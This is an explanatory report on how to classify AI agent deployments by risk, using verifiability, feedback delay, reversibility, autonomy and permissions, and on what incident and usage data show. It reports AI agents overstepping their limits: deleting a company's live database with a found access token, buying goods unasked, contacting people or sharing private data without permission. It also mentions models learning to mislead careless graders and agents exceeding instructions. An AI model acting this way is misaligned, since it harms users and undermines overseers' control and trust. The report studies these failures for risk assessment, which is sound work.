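A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above that at Level IV. The level determines which safeguards the department needs. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for example, projects at Levels II to IV need peer review, and higher levels need more experts.

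Another 41 questions award up to 77 points for existing or planned safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% and Level III. With 62 safeguard points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II, but with 61 it stays at Level III. Points beyond 62 don't lower the risk score any further.

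Adding points lets a low score in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would have 52 points, or 31%, which counts as "moderate impact". Real systems are unlikely to have that profile, but it shows how little an irreversible decision can add to the total. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page described the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The current page lists reversibility and duration among several factors.

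Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it treats unknown risks as low. A scheme for AI deployments should instead assume the detection rate is low until someone measures it.

A points system is useful because other people can check it. Departments have to publish their results, so outsiders can challenge a doubtful assessment more easily than if a committee had simply declared a project "moderate".

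### Rules and minimums

The EU AI Act uses reversibility as a criterion but doesn't quantify it. The Act places extra duties on uses of AI that it lists as high-risk, and Article 7 sets out what the European Commission must consider before adding a use to the list. In the text adopted in June 2024, the criteria include the possible extent of the harm, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights can't count as easily reversible.

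This exception stops the Commission from treating an injury as reversible because someone later corrected a database. For other outcomes, the criterion does not distinguish correction from reversal, although correcting a record can leave the original harm in place. The Commission weighs the criteria by judgement to reach a yes or no. If the answer is yes, providers must manage risks, keep automatic logs and arrange human oversight, among other duties listed in the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Because the list names uses of AI, two companies with the same use can get the same classification even if only one has working backups.

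Tomašev and colleagues go further and link particular combinations of features to particular actions. Besides the features already mentioned, they include uncertainty, subjectivity and "contextuality", meaning how much background information a task needs and how sensitive that information is.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| The task is minor, predictable and short | Skip the formal delegation procedure |
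| The task is minor and easy to reverse | Give trusted agents standing permissions |
| The task is critical and needs sensitive context | Grant access only for the task, with human approval where appropriate |
| The output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify | Split the task until each part has a suitable check |
| A reversible part fails | Reassign it automatically |
| A critical, irreversible part fails | Stop immediately or call in a person |

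These rules don't need a common scale, and each leads directly to an action. Splitting the housing memo would give the adviser a list of findings she could check separately. But someone would still have to weigh the findings, and splitting that judgement into smaller parts may not make it easier to verify.

The rules don't set thresholds for words such as "critical", and they can't rank two irreversible tasks. Tomašev and colleagues present them as a proposal, so it is not yet known whether they would reduce harm.

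A minimum rule is stricter. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, would require a deployment to have six things:

- a defined scope that covers its actual use
- a reliable way to check outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a plan for restricting or withdrawing the system

Each item scores 1 or 0, and the lowest score is the overall score. A deployment that meets five of the six items scores zero and can't go ahead, even though its average would be 83%. Many existing products would fail. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US regulator, which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after release.

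The rule makes sense where one safeguard can't replace another. Excellent monitoring doesn't help someone a system has wrongly refused a loan if she can't appeal. The rule is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because a deployment scores zero whether it lacks one item or all six, whatever the stakes. Konrad and colleagues would also publish the six separate scores, which shows what is missing but not how much harm a fault would do.

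### The cost of verification

Catalini and colleagues compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. Their formula for the cost of verification is

c_H = w t_fb / S_nm

Here w is the value of the expert's time, t_fb is the feedback delay, and S_nm is the expert's stock of relevant experience. The formula uses the whole delay, not just the hours spent checking, because Catalini and colleagues treat the expert as responsible for the outcome until it becomes clear. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

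Suppose an expert's time is worth $400 a day and her experience is 20 on some scale. If faults in a code patch appear within a day, verifying the patch costs $400 × 1 / 20 = $20. If the effects of the policy in a memo take three years to appear, verifying the memo costs $400 × 1,095 / 20 = $21,900. With a verification budget, B, of $5,000 per output, the organisation can afford to verify the patch but not the memo. An expert with twice the experience would halve the cost of verifying the memo if she charged the same, but would increase it if she charged more than twice as much.

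The cost of automation, c_A, falls as computing power and available knowledge grow. A task is cheap to automate if c_A is below w, and affordable to verify if the cost of verification, c_H, is below B. Combining these two conditions gives four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

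The zones are most useful for showing how a classification changes over time. Before language models, policy memos were expensive to automate and slow to verify, which put them in the Pure Tacit Zone. Cheaper AI moves them into the Runaway Risk Zone even though the memos haven't changed. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing power can increase much faster than human experience. Automation may even reduce that experience by taking over the routine work that junior staff learn from.

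The formula has two weaknesses as a guide to harm. First, it has no term for reversibility. The agent that edits customer records has the highest expected loss of the three examples, but it falls in the Safe Industrial Zone because its errors show almost immediately and c_H is therefore close to zero. Second, an organisation might set a larger verification budget because the stakes are high, but in the formula that would only make the agent look safer.

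The formula can also overstate the cost of a check. The adviser doesn't have to wait three years to find out that a memo left out seven evaluations. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this, because they expect better logs and audits to shorten the effective delay.

They also measure exposure by multiplying the degree of misalignment by the share of work that nobody can reliably verify and by the volume of work. For the memos, misalignment is q = 0.02, the unverified share is 1 − d = 0.6 and the volume is 1,000, so the score is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, which is the number of misaligned memos that escape detection. An organisation that would tolerate six could limit itself to 500 memos. But the customer records score only 8, because this measure counts faults but not what each one costs.

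### Autonomy levels and permissions

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, instead classifies agents by how much freedom they have. It defines five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
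| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves important actions and removes obstacles |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

The argument for this approach is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy. Even a very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, so a company can limit an agent's freedom without first working out how it might misbehave. The level also determines when a person can catch an error.

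But autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm an agent's errors do when people miss them. A Level 5 agent in a closed simulation may be harmless, while a Level 4 agent can destroy live data after one careless approval. The essay similarly acknowledges that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that does so alone.

Autonomy is also hard to measure separately from capability. The essay proposes giving an agent tasks without help and then adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that acts alone and often fails could therefore be assigned a lower autonomy level than one that acts alone and succeeds, even though it is just as free to do harm.

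*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) divides decision-making authority into 20 steps, but authority is only one of its eight dimensions. Another is how much auditing the process and the output need. Code for an economic model may need both audited, because it can run without errors and still rest on the wrong assumptions. The housing memo also needs both audited.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on where a system operates, which tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do with them. They argue that researchers don't yet understand how a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, whereas operators can restrict its access now. They want operators to check whether the task requires each tool and to consider every action the tool makes possible. The deletion of PocketOS's database supports this approach, because the danger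 came from the agent's access token, not its task.

Stix and colleagues also sort possible outcomes by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their lowest category, "deviation", covers everything below the threshold for a national-level event. All three deployments in the worked example would belong there, so the scale is too coarse for most organisations.

Working through every permission can take a long time. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) suggests starting with the mistakes a model makes on realistic test questions. In its example, an intelligence analyst with "secret" clearance asks an AI system to summarise 11 pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking, and the system could wrongly treat them as unclassified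 and include them in the summary.

Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the system might have, then look for those that the wrong answers require and the right answer doesn't. They find two, which are permission to add markings to the notes and permission to summarise unmarked lines. Without these, the system can still suggest markings for a person to review, but it can't release the unmarked material. The method depends on the test revealing the relevant mistakes, and it can't help if the right and wrong actions need the same permissions.

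Policy memos have that problem. A model needs the same permissions to read the evaluations and write text whether it does the job well or badly, and it needs no permission to leave something out. The table compares how different schemes would treat the memos and the customer records.

| Basis of the scheme | Policy memos | Agent editing customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $122,000 | $162,000 |
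| Product of FMEA scores | 160 | 144 |
| Cost of verification | Runaway Risk Zone | Safe Industrial Zone |
| Permissions | Low concern, because it only reads and writes documents | High concern, because it changes live data |
| Autonomy | Depends on the user's role | Depends on the user's role |

Sorting deployments by how much effort it takes to verify their output flags the memos but misses the customer records, and sorting them by permissions does the opposite. An organisation that can't estimate losses in dollars could use both features and look closely at any deployment that either one flags.

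### What to score

The right unit to classify is usually the deployment, because a model or a job title covers too many different tasks. A single score for "consulting", for example, would hide where AI helps and where it hurts. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's abilities.

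Even one deployment may be too broad to score as a whole if its actions differ greatly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 runs on customer records only correct spelling, with no lasting damage if they go wrong. The other 100 delete accounts, and a wrong deletion costs $200,000. The average lasting damage is still $20,000 and the expected loss is still $162,000, but $160,200 of that loss comes from the deletions. If a person reviewed only those 100 runs and raised the detection rate for them from 0.6 to 0.95, the total loss would fall to $22,000. Scoring the two actions separately shows that the reviewer should spend their time on the deletions.

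It also helps to keep one score without safeguards and another with them. Suppose a company adds backups, which reduce the expected loss on customer records from $162,000 to $10,000, and reclassifies the deployment as low-risk. A new manager might then see a low-risk system with expensive backups and cancel them. Canada's tool partly prevents this, because adding the required safeguards doesn't by itself lower a project's level.

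### Agreement between raters

A classification isn't much use if two people give the same deployment very different scores. Lubars and Tan, in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), asked online workers how much of various tasks they would want AI to do, from none to all. They covered 100 tasks and collected about five ratings for each in two surveys. In one survey, people imagined doing the task themselves, and in the other, they imagined asking someone else to do it. Lubars and Tan measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

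α = 1 − OBSERVED DISAGREEMENT / DISAGREEMENT EXPECTED BY CHANCE

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were 0.063 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking someone else. Disagreement was therefore 94% and 83% of what chance would produce.

Much of this disagreement was probably a matter of taste. Two of the most contentious tasks were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner, and people don't need to agree about those. Whether a company can restore a deleted record is a question of fact, so raters should agree about it more often. The survey also found no statistically significant link between how risky people thought a task was and how much of it they would give to AI, so willingness to delegate is a poor substitute for assessing risk.

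Organisations can improve agreement by asking for evidence instead of impressions.

| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| How easy is the output to check? | How many of 100 planted errors did reviewers catch? |
| How soon do errors show? | How many days did it take to discover each of the last ten faults? |
| How reversible is an error? | When did someone last restore a record from the backup, and what was missing? |

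The question about the last ten faults will make the delay look too short, because it leaves out faults that nobody has discovered yet.

When raters still disagree, averaging their ratings can hide the reason. If one engineer rates an agent's errors as easy to undo and another rates them as impossible to undo, perhaps only the second knows that the agent can also delete the backups. Konrad and colleagues recommend reporting disagreements between evaluators instead of averaging their ratings, which would reveal that information.

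### Scoring by language models

A large organisation may have too many tasks to score by hand. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score thousands of tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to explain which tasks people use AI for, not where AI does harm. Gemini rated each task from 1 to 10 on 35 parameters, based on the task's official description. The researchers used a setting that reduces random variation, but a model can still give the same wrong score every time.

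One of the parameters was the consequence of errors. Agarwal and colleagues averaged it with four others, including time pressure and the number of steps, to get a "complexity" score. A task that scored 10 for consequences and 2 for the other four would score only 3.6. None of the 35 parameters measured how easily someone could check the output, how soon errors would show or whether anyone could undo them.

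Adding those parameters would help, but a task description would still omit most of the relevant information. The description "Update customer records" is the same whether or not a company has backups, a difference worth $152,000 in the worked example. A model would also need the agent's permissions, the backup settings and the results of any planted-error tests.

The organisation could test such a model by having people carefully score 50 deployments and comparing their scores with the model's. It should pay most attention to deployments that the model rates much safer than people do, because underestimating the risk could leave a dangerous deployment without checks, while overestimating it wastes some reviewing time.

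### When to score again

Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. They must then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in fast-changing conditions or are at Level III or IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also calls for a new assessment after significant modifications. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that developers would have to renew when an agent's tools or surroundings change.

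In terms of the loss formula, different changes call for different new estimates.

| What changed | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| The model | q, and also d, because its faults may look different |
| The agent's tools or permissions | r and h |
| The reviewers or their workload | d |
| Backups or the time allowed for undoing an action | r |
| How often people use the system | N |
| What other people do with the output | h and r |

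Some of these changes happen without anyone deciding to redesign the system, as when the PocketOS agent found an access token. A yearly review could easily miss them. Organisations can catch more of them by having their software request a new assessment whenever an agent gains access to a new credential or tool.

Adding an AI reviewer also calls for a new estimate of the detection rate. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can make more work appear verifiable while faults still get through because both systems miss the same ones. If the department adds an AI reviewer for its memos, it should run another planted-error test before moving the memos to a safer category.

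## How well the features predict harm in real deployments

A classification is useful only if the deployments it marks as dangerous do more harm than the others. Experiments support some of the steps by which a task's features could lead to harm, such as careless graders teaching models to mislead. But people can prevent the harm in practice, for instance by checking irreversible actions more carefully than reversible ones. Only data from real deployments can show whether the features predict harm, and nobody seems to have collected suitable data yet.

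### What a fair test needs

The researchers would have to score the features before they know the outcome, because knowing it could change their scores. Until PocketOS lost its database, most people would have rated work in its test environment as easy to undo.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, unintentionally show how little a formula proves when someone fits it to a known disaster. They multiply the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the size of the harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They put the chance that a failure leads to harm at 0.9 and the largest possible loss at $500 million, then work backwards:

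440 / (0.9 × 500) = 0.98

Srivastava and Sah conclude that the update was almost certain to fail. But if someone had stopped the trading sooner and the firm had lost $45 million, their calculation would have given the same update a 0.1 chance of failure. The case can only serve as an illustration, which is how they present it.

The outcomes used to test the features should come from an audit of randomly chosen runs, because complaints and news reports cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

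The features also have to predict harm better than simpler measures do. Anyone can record a deployment's industry in a few seconds and its level of autonomy in a few minutes, while scoring verifiability, feedback delay and reversibility takes days. If industry and autonomy predict harm equally well, there is little reason to score the other three.

Srivastava and Sah describe a study that would test whether more automation leads to more harm, but they leave it to future work. The study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from deployments with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference. Experts would have to code the level of automation. The data should also include failures that someone caught before they did harm, and the number of deployments the incidents came from. No published study appears to have run such a test, either for automation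 or for the three features.

### Studies that come close

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, rated five tasks for privacy, stakes and reversibility before asking 20 computer science students to complete them with OpenClaw. The students trusted the agent least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task on which they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They did not react the same way to a task with higher stakes, choosing which version of an assignment to submit, even though the researchers had rated it as irreversible too.

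Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. That is plausible, but only one of the five tasks sent anything to another person, so something else about the email task could explain the result. They also measured trust rather than harm. A student could feel uneasy about a good email that did no harm, or be happy with the wrong file and lose marks for it.

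*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* has data on damage in real work. It found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what a coding agent had done.

| What the episode cost | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Only effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Nothing, or impossible to tell | 0.99% |

Damage was hard to reverse far more often when it affected systems outside the project. The reported percentages imply that this was the case in 5 of 49 such episodes, compared with 1 of 1,040 when only the code or the current task was affected. An organisation could use this to assess risk in advance, because it can usually find out whether an agent has access to outside systems.

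However, a language model assigned both labels afterward, from the same conversation. Its severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample, so a few mistakes among the 11 serious episodes could change the comparison completely. The developers also helped keep the rate of lasting damage low. In 91% of the cases where the logs show how a problem was resolved, the agent corrected it after the developer objected. People who can't read code, or aren't watching, would probably have had worse results with the same agents.

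### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, assembled the largest collection of agent failures directly relevant to the three features. They started with two public collections of news about AI going wrong, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched these for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

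They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 candidates: 135 because the system wasn't an agent, 52 because there was no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. To estimate how many the search had missed, they read 280 of the remaining records and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 230, so the collection probably holds around three-quarters of the relevant records.

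Two researchers independently coded some of the cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.85 for whether to include a case, 0.95 for whether the agent had low or high autonomy, and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the 12 types of failure. People can therefore sort incidents consistently once they have read what happened, but this is easier than sorting deployments before anything has gone wrong.

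Three of the 12 types roughly match the features. The percentages in the table are shares of all incidents at that level of autonomy.

| Type of failure | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
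| The people affected could not undo it, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Wang and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each failure is, and draw no conclusions from the differences between them. The counts therefore don't establish that unnoticed errors are the most common danger, or that autonomy makes them rarer.

Their caution is justified. The collection contains only failures, so it has no information about deployments where similar work went well. The figure of 54 out of 60 also results partly from their definitions, because they coded autonomy as low when a person takes part at each step, and that person will usually have a chance to step in. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the two columns differ in the age of the agents as well as in their autonomy.

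The record also lacks most of what a researcher would need to score the features. Neither repository records how autonomous the agent was, whether it had to ask for approval, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reports to public databases are voluntary and usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Without that material, a reader often can't tell misalignment from a capability failure.

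### Why hidden harm looks like safety

Suppose two deployments each do harm in 100 runs a year. People discover 80% of the harmful runs in the first and 10% in the second.

| | First deployment | Second deployment | Second deployment, if it did five times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Share discovered | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful runs on record | 80 | 10 | 50 |

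In the record, the second deployment looks eight times as safe as the first, although the two are equally harmful. It would look more harmful than the first only if it did more than eight times as much harm.

Incident data is especially hard to use for testing the three features, because some of them also affect which faults people discover. If an output is hard to check and its consequences are slow to appear, its faults are more likely to go unrecorded, so incident data will tend to understate the danger of such work. With reversibility, the bias probably goes the other way. Someone who restores a deleted file in a minute has no reason to tell a journalist, so irreversible errors are overrepresented in incident databases.

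A researcher who knew the discovery rates could correct for them by dividing 80 by 0.8 and 10 by 0.1, which gives 100 both times. A researcher who knew only that the second rate was between 5% and 50% could conclude that 10 recorded cases meant between 20 and 200 real ones. Srivastava and Sah recommend reporting such ranges, and narrowing them requires an audit.

An incident can be counted only if someone discovers it and then makes it public. Deloitte's invented references became public because an outsider told the press. Companies seldom volunteer such news to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). They may not have broken any rules, since they have to disclose only what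 would matter to a reasonable investor. Filings therefore can't fill the gaps in databases that depend on the press, which Allmendinger and colleagues say favour large, English-speaking organisations.

Serious failures may be the ones most likely to stay hidden. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 experienced users descriptions of ways agents fail. The failures users considered more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure the fewest users had encountered, perhaps because it is rare, but it can also happen without the user ever finding out. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it consists of opinions about how noticeable failures are, not measurements of how many people noticed them.

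Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because that also depends on how much people use them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-harm connected with conversational AI is increasing but use is increasing faster, so harm per use is falling. For harms too private for people to report, the paper recommends surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

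### The same task in different configurations

Wang and colleagues also object to classifying by task at all, arguing that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it may do before a person is involved again. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Had it only been able to report its findings, he would have received a list. A scheme that scores the task "find cheap eggs" would give both versions of the agent the same score.

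Scoring the deployment instead of the task accounts for the egg purchase, because permission to spend money is part of the deployment. It also avoids assuming, as a scheme based only on autonomy would, that less autonomy means fewer failures. All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so Wang and colleagues expect that reducing an agent's autonomy will often change the form of a failure rather than prevent it.

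They argue by comparing different incidents, not by running one task twice. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to the latter because it reports results for six configurations on the same email tasks. The table shows the share of trials in which each configuration did something it had no permission to do, out of the trials that counted for that failure.

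| Configuration | Contacted someone without permission | Gave private data to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 9 of 58 (16%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 29 of 59 (49%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 56 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 of 54 (44%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Fo, without guardrails | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Fo | 3 of 57 (5%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |

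The rates of the two failures differ a great deal between configurations. OpenClaw shared private data more often than it contacted people without permission, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse, so no single score for these tasks could have predicted both results. But some configurations are named after a model and others after the software around one, so the table can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the set-up. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating the set-up, unauthorised contact fell from 6 trials to 3 with guardrails, a difference that could easily be chance.

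Real coding sessions show a similar pattern. When command-line agents damaged something, the damage reached the wider project or outside systems in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for agents inside a code editor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* suggests that this is because command-line agents more often take actions such as publishing software. It also cautions that the two settings involved different agents and different work.

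Scoring deployments reasonably answers the objection, but only if the scorer knows the configuration. PocketOS's founder did not know what his access token allowed. Scoring deployments also doesn't show how much the task itself contributes to harm. If permissions and checks account for nearly all the differences in harm, an organisation could classify deployments by those and ignore the task. The housing memo suggests that this would go too far, since no change of permissions would make its conclusion easy to verify. A fair test should therefore score the task alone, the configuration alone, and the two together.

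### What agents do on an ordinary day

Usage data can supply the totals needed to calculate how often harm occurs, which incident records lack. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude labelled each call.

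| What Claude's labels indicated | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action was irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% |
| A person was involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person was involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The work was software engineering | nearly 50% |

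The 0.8% is a share of actions, and the share of runs or deployments that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If every run had 100 actions, there would be 0.8 irreversible actions per run on average. The share of runs containing one could then be anywhere from 0.8%, if a few runs consisted entirely of irreversible actions, to 80%, if no run contained more than one. Anthropic can't reliably link the actions of customers' agents into sessions, so it can't tell from its data where in that range the true share lies. Counting actions also gives extra weight to work that takes many small steps, such as programming.

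Irreversible actions are so rare that even a small error rate in the labels could distort their measured share. If Claude wrongly labeled one in every 200 reversible actions as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8% of actions labeled irreversible. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was. The labels also don't distinguish real work from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions came from security evaluations.

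A more serious problem with using this figure to judge harm is that it leaves out what people later do with a model's output. Saving a housing memo would fall among the other 99.2%, because anyone can delete the file. The irreversible step comes months later, when the department spends the money, and no tool call records that.

The fall in human involvement from 87% to 67% is potentially more worrying. If complex work is also harder to check, people are less involved where they are most needed. Anthropic's more benign explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical on long jobs, so experienced users switch to watching and intervening. Data from Claude Code, its coding agent, partly support this. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted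 the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

More frequent interruptions suggest that people are paying attention, but they don't measure how many errors people catch. Most of these users are programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, an adviser watching a model write a memo won't interrupt it for skipping an evaluation if she doesn't know it has skipped one.

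The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, a long time ago for AI agents. The coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* run to April 2026 but cover only programming. Neither source tracks the eventual consequences of actions, so neither can show which deployments did the most harm.

### A feasible study

A study of 120 deployments, about 12 from each of ten organisations, could settle a good part of the question. The researchers would choose 15 deployments for each of the eight combinations of easy or hard to check, fast or slow to show errors, and reversible or irreversible. A random sample would probably contain mostly programming and few irreversible actions.

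A test of the features would use runs that were already a year old, so that slow errors had some time to come to light. Two raters would score each deployment from its job description, permissions and backup settings at the time of the run, without seeing any record of what went wrong. They would also note its industry and level of autonomy. Srivastava and Sah's target for agreement between raters, a kappa above 0.75, would be a sensible minimum.

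Auditors would then examine 100 randomly chosen runs from each deployment, or 12,000 in all. Ezell and colleagues recommend that organisations keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and the auditors would need all of these. For each run, they would answer five questions:

- Did the system depart from what its users wanted?
- Could it have done otherwise, for example when given the same job with a better prompt?
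- Did anyone catch the fault before it took effect?
- If not, how long did it take someone to find it?
- What did it cost?

At half an hour per run, this would take 6,000 hours, or three to four years of one person's work. Language models could do some of the sorting. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 agreed closely with a human coder on the basic facts of an incident, such as the kind of harm and the organisations involved (a kappa of 0.92). But people should estimate the costs, because a model's severity labels matched the experts' poorly in the coding study. The researchers should also plant some known faults among the runs, because auditors miss things too.

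If 2% of runs are misaligned, the auditors should find up to 240 such runs. That is about two per deployment, and by chance around 13% of deployments would have none in the sample. The study could therefore compare groups of deployments but not rank individual ones. It would also probably miss rare disasters. If a catastrophic deletion happens once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 12,000 has about an 11% chance of including one. The researchers could catch more of these by sampling more heavily where a disaster is possible. They might, for example, audit 1% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs that contain an irreversible action, then count each misaligned run in the first group 100 times and each one in the second group five times to correct for the uneven sampling.

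Organisations' precautions could hide a feature's real effect on harm. If they check irreversible actions very carefully, deployments that take such actions may do no more harm than others, and reversibility will look irrelevant. Scoring each deployment with and without its safeguards would help to reveal this. So would comparing cases just below and just above a fixed threshold for human review, as Srivastava and Sah suggest. If a company's agent can make refunds of up to £500 alone and needs approval above that, refunds of £490 and £510 should be similar in every other way. A difference in their error rates would then show the effect of the approval step, provided that the agent hasn't learned to split large refunds into small ones.

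Access would be the hardest part of auditing real outcomes. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, explain that developers find agents exceeding their instructions by monitoring their own private traffic, which independent evaluators can't see. Lim and Neo instead take the beginning of a real coding session and have another model simulate the rest. In a test on 90 audits, a judge couldn't reliably tell the simulated continuations from the real sessions. This could be a cheap way to estimate how often a model misbehaves in different configurations, but it can't replace auditing real outcomes because simulations don't cause actual losses, such as a deleted database.

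The researchers should publish their criterion for failure before they start. They could rank the deployments by score and measure what share of the total loss per run falls in the top fifth. With a useless score, that share would be about 20%. If half of the misaligned runs got past the checks, there would be about 120 faults with very unequal losses, so a gap of 10 percentage points between two ways of ranking could easily be chance. Requiring a gap of at least 15 points would be safer. For example, if 35% of the loss fell in the top fifth when deployments were ranked by autonomy, at least 50% would have to fall there when they were ranked by the three features.

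| Result | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| The features beat both autonomy and industry by at least 15 points | Classify deployments by the features |
| Autonomy or industry comes within 15 points of the features | Treat the classification as having failed, and use the simpler predictor |
| The features win when raters score the whole deployment, but not when they score only the task | Score each configuration separately, and score it again when it changes |
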